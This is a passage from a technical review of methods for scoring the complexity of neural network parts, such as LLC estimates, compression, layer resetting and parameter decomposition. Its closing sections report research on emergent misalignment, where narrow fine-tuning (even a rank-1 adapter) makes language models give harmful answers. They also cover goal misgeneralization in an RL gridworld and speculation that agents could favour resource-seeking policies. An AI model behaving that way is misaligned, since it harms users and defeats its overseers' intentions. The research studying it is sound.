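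The same contrast appeared among heads and among MLPs, so the finding is not simply a difference between the two. But the contrast depends on the cutoff. At a cutoff of one thousandth, it nearly disappeared, with correlations of 0.08 for circuit components and 0.12 for the others.

The sampler that left the region still produced estimates related to the network's development. They had a correlation of 0.46, after adjustments, with how well researchers could read off the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. But changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates mostly followed the slow trend and gave little indication of when the network's representation changed.

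### Eight heads that cover for one another

The eight heads in layer 0 are a real example of the redundancy that makes component scores hard to add. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the contrast, originally 3.55, by 2.80. Ablating any one of them alone had little effect, and the eight individual effects summed to just 0.08.

Across training, changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the individual ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the joint effect. Adding up measurements of single heads therefore did not show how much the network depended on the group.

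The gap between 0.71 and 0.03 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the individual effects were measured by KL divergence and the joint effect by contrast. When both are measured by contrast, the correlations are 0.22 for the individual effects and 0.03 for the joint effect. The summed traces still fail to track the joint effect, but they also track the individual effects much less well than under KL divergence.

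Ji and colleagues also scored the eight heads as one component, expecting interactions to make the group's score lower than the sum of the eight separate scores.

| Training step | Joint ablation effect | Sum of single effects | Group score | Sum of single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 3.90 | 4.14 |

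As predicted, the group's score at the final checkpoint was below the sum. The 5.8% gap was well beyond the sampling error, but its size is a poor guide to redundancy. The gap was only about 2% at step 32,000, when the ablation effects were furthest from adding up, and was largest at the end of training, when they nearly added up.

The small gaps do not show that the heads are modular either, because the scores are nearly proportional to the Fisher trace and would nearly add up even if the heads were not modular.

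### Interactions between pairs

Some interactions do not appear in the Fisher matrix at all. Ji and colleagues construct a network with eight possible outputs, labelled by three signs x, y and z that are each +1 or −1. The raw score of each output is

a·x + b·y + κ·a·b·z

where a and b are changes to the strength of two components, both starting at 0, and κ sets how strongly the components interact. The Fisher matrix and the LLC at the starting point are the same for every κ. But setting a and b to −1, which corresponds to ablating both components, changes the predictions by log cosh κ more than the two separate effects combined. This excess is zero when κ is 0 and about 1.3 when κ is 2.

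The researchers looked for such interactions in Pythia-1B by changing the strength of two components at once. They measured interaction curvature, their term for the part of the resulting change in predictions that no combination of the two separate responses could produce. They also measured how far the effect of ablating both components together differed from the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. They then compared interaction curvature with the amount by which this difference exceeded the one expected from a simplified network without this kind of interaction.

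On three new sets of strings, the median correlation across training was between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 pairs from the circuit and about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The relationship was consistent but weak. The result may not be typical of other circuits, because 28 of the circuit pairs came from the eight heads in layer 0.

### How far the results extend

The study covers one training run of one model on one synthetic task. When Ji and colleagues repeated the final comparison on brackets in natural text, the correlation between component scores and ablation effects fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Among the attention heads it was −0.18, so ablating heads with higher scores tended to have slightly smaller effects.

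The natural text contained only 177 closing brackets to predict, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for it. Removing the stack directions from layers 1 to 5 still lowered accuracy on the natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%, so the weak result is probably not because the network stops using those directions there.

The disagreement was not only due to the large size of full ablation, since reducing each component's output by just 1% gave a correlation of 0.19. Random changes to a component's weights and changes to the strength of its output test different directions, and the results for those directions appear to agree much less on natural text. The choice of units also mattered here. Using changes of the same absolute size for every weight raised the correlation to 0.56 on the same network and text.

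The comparisons were also made after the fact. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have used the LLC to detect transitions and match them to known events after training, but have not yet shown that it can predict a transition. Ji and colleagues likewise started with a circuit they had already found, in a task whose correct algorithm was known in advance.

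## Other ways to score a part: compression, resetting, and the smallest working circuit

The refined LLC is difficult to estimate in large networks, and in Pythia-1B the estimates were hard to distinguish from simple sensitivity. Researchers can also score part of a network by compressing its weights, resetting them to their values before training, learning a new division of the weights into parts, or searching for the smallest circuit that still performs a behaviour.

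### Compression

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest value on a grid. A network whose weights need little precision should tolerate a coarse grid. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* tests whether this tolerance varies with the LLC in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights.

The procedure has two settings, a limit m and an even number q. The grid has q − 1 evenly spaced values from −m to m, and any weight outside that range moves to the nearer end. With q = 8, the values are −m, −2m/3, −m/3, 0, m/3, 2m/3 and m, and each weight takes three bits. For each q, the researchers choose the m that gives the lowest loss. The score is the smallest q at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5, so a higher score means a less compressible network.

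The link to the LLC comes from the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the best account of some data is the one that describes them most briefly. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture. The sender transmits a setting of the weights, then the data in a code based on that network's predictions. The researchers prove that, if some setting reproduces the true distribution, some code of this kind is about λ log n longer than the ideal one for n examples. A lower LLC therefore means a shorter description.

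The argument for quantization is less formal. A grid with spacing h divides the space of d weights into cells of volume h^d. The researchers assume that the grid is fine enough when a cell is no larger than the region within tolerance ε, whose volume is about ε^λ. This gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

For example, a network with 1,000 weights and an LLC of 100 would need 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 1/1024, or one bit per weight. Halving the tolerance would add 100 bits, the same number as the LLC.

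In the Pythia models, the score rose with the estimated LLC during training, and linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98. These fits are encouraging, but they cover selected ranges of checkpoints, and any two measures that rise steadily during training would show some agreement.

The sizes do not match the formula either. The LLC estimates were in the hundreds, so for a model with a billion weights the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The formula leaves out constants, but even doubling the LLC would barely change its prediction, whereas the measured precision clearly increased. The tolerance of 0.5 is also large, typically dividing the probability of the correct token by about 1.65, while the LLC describes the limit as the tolerance shrinks towards zero.

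The researchers also compressed models by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with higher LLCs could generally be compressed less this way, although the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. In another test, the researchers removed randomly chosen attention heads and retrained the remaining weights for 1,000 steps, but the resulting curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

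All of these scores are for whole models. To apply quantization to one component, a researcher could round its weights, leave all the others at full precision and find the coarsest grid that keeps the loss within tolerance. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) does something similar with blocks of layers, storing one block in a 4-bit format and the rest in a 16-bit format, then measuring the drop in performance. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was most sensitive to quantizing the layers that the study associates with forming an abstract representation of the problem. Because each block is tested at the same precision, the result shows how much the model relies on each one. To score complexity, a researcher would instead fix the acceptable drop in performance and find how much precision each block needs.

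Even that version could mistake sensitivity for complexity. If rounding errors behave like independent random noise and the loss is quadratic, a grid with spacing h raises the loss by an average of

h² · (sum of the curvatures) / 24

The acceptable spacing then depends only on the sum of the curvatures, which is the Hessian trace. Two components with the same trace would have the same acceptable spacing, even if their LLCs were very different. To distinguish them, a compression method would have to give each direction its own precision.

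### Resetting a layer

An older approach tests whether a layer needed training at all. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers, then reset one layer at a time to its initial random weights and measured the error on test images without retraining. They call a layer "ambient" if resetting it does little harm and "critical" if it does a lot.

In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its initial weights was very damaging, but resetting any single later layer had little effect. Replacing any layer's weights with newly drawn random ones reduced accuracy to chance. The later layers were therefore necessary, but their initial weights worked about as well as their trained ones, presumably because the rest of the network had adapted to those initial weights. How far a layer's weights had moved during training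 did not predict how damaging it was to reset them.

The next table gives error rates for ResNets, image classifiers built from blocks that each add their output to their input. CIFAR10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a larger and harder set. The third column gives the average error rate after resetting a single block. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks in which these blocks either kept their initial weights throughout or were absent. None of the experiments reset, froze or removed the first block of each stage.

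| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet152, CIFAR10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

In ResNet152 on CIFAR10, resetting one block raises the error by only 0.2 percentage points on average. But Zhang and colleagues found that layers that are robust to being reset individually are generally not robust to being reset together. Resetting all of these "ambient" layers at once seriously harmed performance, though the researchers could reset about half the layers of some networks by choosing them carefully.

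Training with the blocks frozen from the start did much less damage than resetting them together afterwards, because the other weights can learn to compensate only in the first case. A component's marginal contribution differs from its frozen score in the same way.

A harmless reset is evidence about a layer's complexity. The initial weights contain nothing from the training data, so the layer stores nothing from training that the network needs, as long as the other layers stay unchanged. If the reset does cause harm, the amount of harm measures the layer's importance, as in an ablation, rather than how much the layer learned.

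### Module criticality

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) turned this experiment into a complexity measure in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*. They use "module" to mean a single linear transformation, such as one convolutional layer, which does not imply that the network is modular in the sense used here.

Let D be the distance between a module's initial and trained weights. The procedure moves the module back along a straight line until only a fraction α of that distance remains, then adds random noise of size σ to each weight. All other modules keep their trained weights. The criticality of the module is the smallest value of

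(α · D / σ)²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen threshold. Both α and σ must lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training. One still works at α = 0.2 with noise of 0.1, so its criticality is at most 400. The other works only at its trained weights and tolerates noise of at most 0.05, so its criticality is 40,000. A module that still works at its initial weights has a criticality of 0.

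Chatterji and colleagues define a network's criticality as the sum of its modules' criticalities. They compared this total with the gap between test and training error for nine image classifiers. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 on both CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, higher than for any other measure they tried. On CIFAR10, the correlation was 0.16 for the number of parameters and 0.38 for the distance from the initial weights.

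A τ of 0.55 for nine networks means that the two rankings put 28 of the 36 possible pairs in the same order. But 14 of the 36 pairs compare a convolutional network with one of two fully connected networks, which have far higher errors. Among the seven convolutional networks alone, the published CIFAR10 figures give the same order for 14 of 21 pairs, a τ of about 0.33.

The scores sum by definition, but the theory behind the measure does not justify this sum. Chatterji and colleagues derive their measure from a bound on the error on new data. The bound requires moving and disturbing all the modules at once, but their practical measure tests each module while the others are intact. If two modules can each replace the other, either can be reset to its initial weights while the other is intact, so their criticalities sum to 0 even though the network doesn't work without at least one of them.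 The frozen scores for the loss u²v² fail in the same way.

Later studies adapted resetting to other questions:

- *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) used it to study how the difficulty of a task affects the layers of agents trained by reward.
- *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) kept the sum over modules but also measured criticality along the path that training had taken, in addition to the straight line.
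- *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reset one layer and retrained it on correctly labelled examples while the rest stayed frozen. If the network could then reproduce the wrong labels of other examples, the reset layer was not needed to memorize them. If it could not, the result was inconclusive, because retraining might have found a different solution.
- *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced layers of fine-tuned language models with the versions from before fine-tuning. Across five models with five data sets each, the layers whose replacement most increased the loss were largely the same whatever the fine-tuning data.

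### Learning the parts by parameter decomposition

Compression and resetting require choosing the parts first, while parameter decomposition searches for them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD).

APD takes a trained network and a set of inputs, and writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which can involve weights in any layer. An optimizer adjusts the components to meet three requirements: they must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. Braun and colleagues derive these requirements by applying the minimum description length principle to the parts of the network that each input uses.

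They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction of its input and produces output along a single direction, and a matrix of rank r needs r such pairs of directions. The score for an input is the sum of the ranks of all the matrices in the components it uses, though the optimizer works with a smooth approximation. In three toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, APD recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

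Rank depends on how the architecture divides the network into layers, which is a weakness in a measure of complexity. The same computation may have a higher rank when it is spread over several layers than when it fits in one. Braun and colleagues speculate that some variation of the weight-refined LLC might avoid this problem. It could also account for how precise each direction needs to be, which rank ignores.

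APD needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For every input, a small learned function gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the whole set to reproduce the original output. The output must therefore stay the same however much of a subcomponent with importance 0 is removed, while a subcomponent with importance 1 is always left intact.

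*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to transformers. It also describes a related method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which looks for directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradients of individual examples rather than the weights.

Requiring unimportant parts to be removable in any combination helps with redundancy. In the backup network from earlier, where either of two weights is enough, at least one must count as important, because removing both would break the network. But the method provides no basis for choosing between them, so the division of importance between the two is arbitrary.

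Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, VPD, tries random removals and also searches for the most damaging ones. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used 9,972, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text.

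Subcomponents in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a head, although easy to score, may not be the network's unit of computation. Every head could score low even if a complex mechanism were spread across them, and a head could score high because it contains several unrelated mechanisms.

The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping just the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached with about 12% of its training compute. The researchers also used optimization to search for harmful ways of removing supposedly unimportant parts. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 with 20 steps of this search and 25 with 160. Ji and colleagues, by comparison, allowed at most 0.02 in Pythia-1B. These results show that many parts marked as unimportant still have some effect,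 although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

The decomposition suggests that a mechanism's complexity could be scored by how many subcomponents it has or by how often they are needed. Counting subcomponents is complicated because a single rank-one matrix can perform two unrelated computations on different inputs. The researchers saw signs of this and added a penalty on frequent use to favor splitting such matrices. They also developed a way to group subcomponents into larger components by description length, but rarely used it because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

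Parameter decomposition assumes a form of modularity, even though it does not take heads or layers as given. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different parts on different inputs, and write that without modularity networks "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". The method relies on differences in which inputs use each part, so a mechanism that is active on every input would be hard to separate from other weights that are always active.

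### The smallest circuit that keeps a behaviour

One can also start from a behaviour, rather than a part, and measure how much of the network it needs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) for 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible answers. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

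Researchers first trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss on a task at or below 0.15. The circuit's nodes were individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the residual stream. They used an optimizer to select which nodes to keep, and fixed every other node at its average activity over the training data. The score is the number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

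Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss on code. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark.

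These circuits also pass tests that circuits in ordinary networks often fail. Each could do its task with the rest of the network's activations held at their averages, and removing it from the intact network severely damaged performance. Researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list was nested, one model averaged a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long enough list would dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

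The size of the smallest circuit measures something different from the refined LLC. It is specific to one behaviour at one level of performance, and for the same behaviour it can be 16 times larger in another model. Part of this difference in size arises because training forces the sparse models to compute with few connections. A small circuit in such a model does not show that ordinary gradient descent would find an equally small one.

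Counting edges also ignores how precise each weight must be. The list-nesting circuit represents depth by the strength of a signal, so some of its weights may need to be more precise than those of a circuit whose signals are either on or off. A description-length score would have to include both the position of each edge and the precision of its weight.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. Their pruning sometimes leaves unnecessary nodes, many nodes are also used in other tasks, and replacing activity with an average is an imperfect test. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. To study existing networks, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones and trained "bridges" to translate activity between the two. Changing a quotation-mark signal in one sparse model had the expected effect on its dense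 counterpart. They propose using this approach on narrow but important subjects, including deception and goal-seeking.

### How the scores compare

Most of these methods don't let the rest of the network adjust. The exceptions are experiments that retrain the other weights after pruning, or train them while some layers stay frozen. Their results are closer to a marginal contribution than to a frozen score, but they depend on which solution the extra training reaches.

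| Score | Are the parts given or found? | Is the rest frozen or free to compensate? | Do the scores sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined LLC | Given, as any chosen set of weights | Frozen at its trained weights | Not in general, because parts can compensate for each other or matter only together |
| Compression of one part | Given | Frozen, unless the researcher retrains it | Not in general, though the average damage from small, independent rounding errors does |
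| Resetting and module criticality | Given, as layers or modules | Frozen, except in experiments that train around untrained layers | Damage from resets does not; criticality does by definition, but the theory needs a joint test |
| Parameter decomposition | Found, assuming that each input uses only a few | Weights are fixed, but the method may remove other unimportant parts | The parts approximately sum to the weights, and the costs add by design, but the total need not equal the LLC |
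| Smallest circuit | Found for each behaviour, from neurons and channels given by the architecture | Fixed at its average activity | No, because circuits can share nodes and edges |

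## Measurements on policies, reward models and misaligned fine-tunes

The components scored so far match brackets, copy text or classify images. The work closest to scoring a goal studies reinforcement learning agents, reward models, and language models that become misaligned after fine-tuning. None of it measures the complexity of a goal on its own, so it matters what the researchers scored in each case.

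### The complexity of a whole policy

A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each possible action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy from rewards instead of correct answers, so there is no prediction loss from which to define an LLC. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues use regret instead:

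regret of a policy = highest achievable expected return − expected return of the policy

The return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards counting for less.

The theory also needs a substitute for the Bayesian posterior. After n trajectories (records of complete episodes), this substitute gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n × estimated regret). Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy formula holds for this posterior, with regret in place of loss. For optimal policies, the proof requires that no possible episode has a return higher than the optimal return from its starting point. This is true if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. A policy that is only locally optimal must also satisfy a condition on the variance of the estimated regret, which must be checked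 for each case.

Their experiment uses a 13-by-13 grid with walls around the edge. The agent is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, reduced by 2% for each step after the first. In the main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The grid allows only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

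Training typically passed through three phases, with long plateaus and rapid transitions between them. The table gives average LLC estimates for 25 training runs, measured at six checkpoints in each phase.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
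| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The regret fell at each transition while the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. The change from phase 2 to phase 3 looks like a change of goal, from the corner to the cheese. If training had stopped in phase 2, the mouse would have headed for the corner in episodes where the designer wanted it to find the cheese. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. It also occurs when the cheese is always in the corner during training, because the agent keeps going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

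However, the LLCs in the table are for whole policies. A network in phase 3 has to locate the cheese in the image and work out which way to move, whereas a network in phase 1 can ignore the image. The difference in LLC includes this extra perception and navigation as well as any difference in what the mouse pursues. Elliott and colleagues propose computing refined LLCs for individual layers, which might reveal changes inside the network that its behaviour does not show, but they did not compute any.

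The estimates also depend on how the network implements its policy, so two networks that behave alike can have different estimates. Late in phase 3, the LLC gradually fell although the policy barely changed. The researchers attribute this to the network learning simpler representations of the same behaviour.

The sampler may also have left the region it was meant to measure, as it did in Pythia-1B. The researchers set nβ to 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that the sampled networks had an average regret 0.33 higher than the trained network's. No episode can return more than 1, so many of the sampled networks must have been much worse at finding the cheese. The increase between phases is large and consistent, but the numbers are probably poor estimates of the exponent.

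### When the simpler policy should win

The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity works as it does for prediction loss. A simpler policy and one with lower regret have the same free energy after n trajectories when

n / log n = (LLC difference) / (regret difference)

Below this number of trajectories, the posterior favours the simpler policy, and above it, the policy with lower regret.

The mean LLC estimates for phases 2 and 3 differ by about 202. If we assume a regret difference of 0.01, the ratio of the LLC difference to the regret difference is 20,200, and the switch comes at about 250,000 trajectories. With a regret difference of 0.1, the switch would come at about 20,000 trajectories.

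These figures depend on the units of reward. If the cheese were worth 10 instead of 1, every regret difference would be ten times larger and the predicted switch would come much earlier, although the LLCs and the best policies would be the same. The rule is therefore better at predicting the order in which policies appear than when they appear. Ordinary prediction loss, by contrast, has a fixed scale because it is the negative logarithm of a probability. Like the free energy formula, the rule describes an idealized posterior, not gradient descent.

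Elliott and colleagues varied how often the cheese appeared in a random cell and how steeply the reward fell with each step, training 14 or 15 networks at each of 12 settings. When the reward fell more steeply, the mouse left phase 1 sooner. This fits the rule, since a steeper fall increases the reward lost by wandering in phase 1 instead of taking the direct route of phase 2. But a larger difference in regret should also produce stronger gradients, so the result doesn't show that complexity caused the delay. At some settings, training skipped phase 2 and went from phase 1 to phase 3.

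The researchers also speculate that, for an agent trained in many different environments, the posterior could favour a resource-seeking policy even if its regret were higher than that of a policy with a separate strategy for each environment. They reason that acquiring resources helps in most environments and may be simpler to represent than many separate strategies. The gridworld experiment does not test this idea.

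### How a score responds to a change in the data

Predicting how the training data will change a complexity score is a separate task from measuring the score. A susceptibility is the rate at which an average over sampled weights changes when the data change slightly. *Structural Inference* defines a susceptibility for any component, using the average rise in loss when only that component's weights vary. The refined LLC is also based on this rise in loss.

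Suppose a small fraction h of the training data is replaced by another kind of data, such as code. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. It can be calculated without sampling again, because it equals

−covariance(rise in loss from the component, loss on the new data − loss on the original data)

taken over weights sampled with the original data. The covariance is positive if the settings that do worse on the new data also tend to be those with a larger rise in loss. Adding the new data makes these settings less probable, so the average rise falls and the susceptibility is negative.

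*Structural Inference* describes the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. Like a data-refined estimate, however, it can respond to a change in curvature that leaves the true LLC the same. Suppose a single weight w has a loss of ½w² on the original data and w² on the new data. If the new data make up 10% of the mixture, the curvature rises from 1 to 1.1. The score is still computed with the original loss, and with an ideal sampler and no localization it falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The susceptibility is therefore negative, although the true LLC is 1/2 for every mixture.

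The new data can also be a single token in a particular context. After subtracting each component's average, a negative value suggests that the component helps predict the token, and a positive value that it hinders the prediction. In the kind of two-layer model that Wang and colleagues studied, these values were barely correlated with the effects of ablation, so they provide different information from ablation. They were also very similar across heads, with one pattern accounting for 99.1% of the variance in the second layer.

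Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in reverse, a method they call patterning. They choose a change in the measured quantities, then solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce it. In the bracket experiment described earlier, they selected training examples by how differently each would affect the LLCs of the nesting and counting solutions. In a small language model, they made the induction circuit form earlier or later by changing how much certain tokens counted in training.

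### Changing what a reward model prefers

A reward model is a network that scores responses to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Many reward models favour long or heavily formatted responses, even when these are worse.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to reduce this bias in a reward model built from the language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained it on 74,508 pairs of responses and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The better response has the more elaborate style in the Easy part of the test and the worse response has it in the Hard part, so a model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard. In the Normal part, the styles match.

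The researchers sampled weights near those of the trained model and estimated how emphasizing each training pair more would change the loss on each part of the test. They then solved for new emphases that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, and trained a new reward model with them. For about 5% of the pairs, the calculated emphasis was negative, so they swapped which response counted as better.

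A finer version used 15 losses, one for each of the three parts of the test on each of five kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test.

| Test | Original data | Reweighted with 3 losses | Reweighted with 15 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
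| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the simpler version, accuracy on the Easy part fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for harmless prompts that a model should answer but might wrongly refuse. Much of the fall came from 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favor of an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut the average emphasis on these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, apparently because they looked like examples of a preference for length. Restoring their emphasis to 1 reduced the fall from 44 percentage points to 13, without weakening the improvement on Hard. With 15 losses, the fall was under two points.

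The emphases calculated for the 9B model also raised accuracy on Hard in other models from the same family, by 16.0 points in a 2B model and 13.6 points in a 27B model. They raised it by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family. This suggests that the emphases reflect something about the data as well as the particular network, at least within one family.

The test is not fully independent, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the emphases and to measure the improvement. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when selecting their settings. The theory describes small changes, but they asked for far larger ones. They took the direction from the theory, and the experiments showed that a large step in that direction was useful. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting signals inside a reward model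 without retraining it, raised a different model's score on Hard by up to 13.2 points.

This calculation uses measured losses on parts of a benchmark, just as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) measures losses on data sets. It does not use a score for any component. The experiment changed what a reward model prefers, but did not measure the complexity of either the old or the new preference.

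### How small an update can make a model misaligned

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower data. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The size of the update that causes this roughly measures how much has to change in the network.

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a trainable adapter to some of the weight matrices. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of columns in the first. A rank-1 adapter for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 2,000 trainable parameters, compared with a million weights in the matrix itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), citing work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that a single rank-1 adapter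 is enough to produce emergent misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared updates of different sizes in Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then collected 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code. With rank-1 adapters, 10.4% of the answers were both coherent and misaligned. This share fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.1% when they trained all the weights.

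They suggest that a low-rank update has too little freedom to build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so it instead strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already represents. This helps somewhat with the task but also affects other answers. With more freedom, training can learn the narrow task directly.

Several results support this explanation. Drake and Eberstadt found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, and they could detect it in the base model, before instruction training. Adding this direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the original model produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for random directions. Rank-32 updates trained on insecure code were concentrated along the direction at 3.7 times the chance level, compared with 1.4 times when all the weights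 were trained.

However, the concentration did not appear when the researchers used a persona direction built without data from misaligned models. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, steering away from the original direction during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28%. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found a common direction of change in four smaller models, and it remained similar for adapters of rank 4 to 128. But in two of those models, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics moved the activity in nearly the same direction, though less far.

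Smaller updates do not always cause more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one adapter at each rank, and the larger adapters also learned their training data better, so rank was not the only difference. They found no trend toward more misalignment at lower ranks in the 7B and 14B versions of the model. Training all the weights of the 32B model on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, close to the 25% for rank-32 adapters. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with misalignment rising steadily with rank. A small update can be enough to cause misalignment, but the effect of its size varies with the model and the data.

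### What the size of an update measures

The size of an update measures the complexity of a change given what the network has already learned. For example, if a program contains two long routines and a single setting that chooses between them, switching routines takes one bit, however long they are. Similarly, a rank-1 adapter may produce broad misalignment because the model learned about harmful behaviour in pretraining, and the adapter only has to make that behaviour more likely. The complexity of the change would be different in a network that had never learned about harmful behaviour.

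Rank is also a crude measure of the update's complexity, because it ignores how precisely the weights must be set. A successful rank-1 adapter shows that an update of that size is sufficient, but not that a smaller one would fail. A researcher could compute a refined LLC for the adapter by letting its weights vary while keeping the original model frozen. The result would still leave out the complexity of whatever the update reuses from the original model.

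Finding which parts of the network produce the misaligned behavior is a separate problem. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three copies of a 3B model, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they selected the five attention heads that contributed most to a direction associated with misalignment, then replaced those heads' outputs with the ones the original model would have produced.

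| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but in each copy the selected heads had a larger effect than any of the ten random sets tried. This is good evidence that much of the misalignment passes through a few heads, but it does not measure their complexity. The update may also be outside those heads, because replacing their outputs removes any changes they pass on from earlier layers.

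### Whether the broad solution is easier to learn

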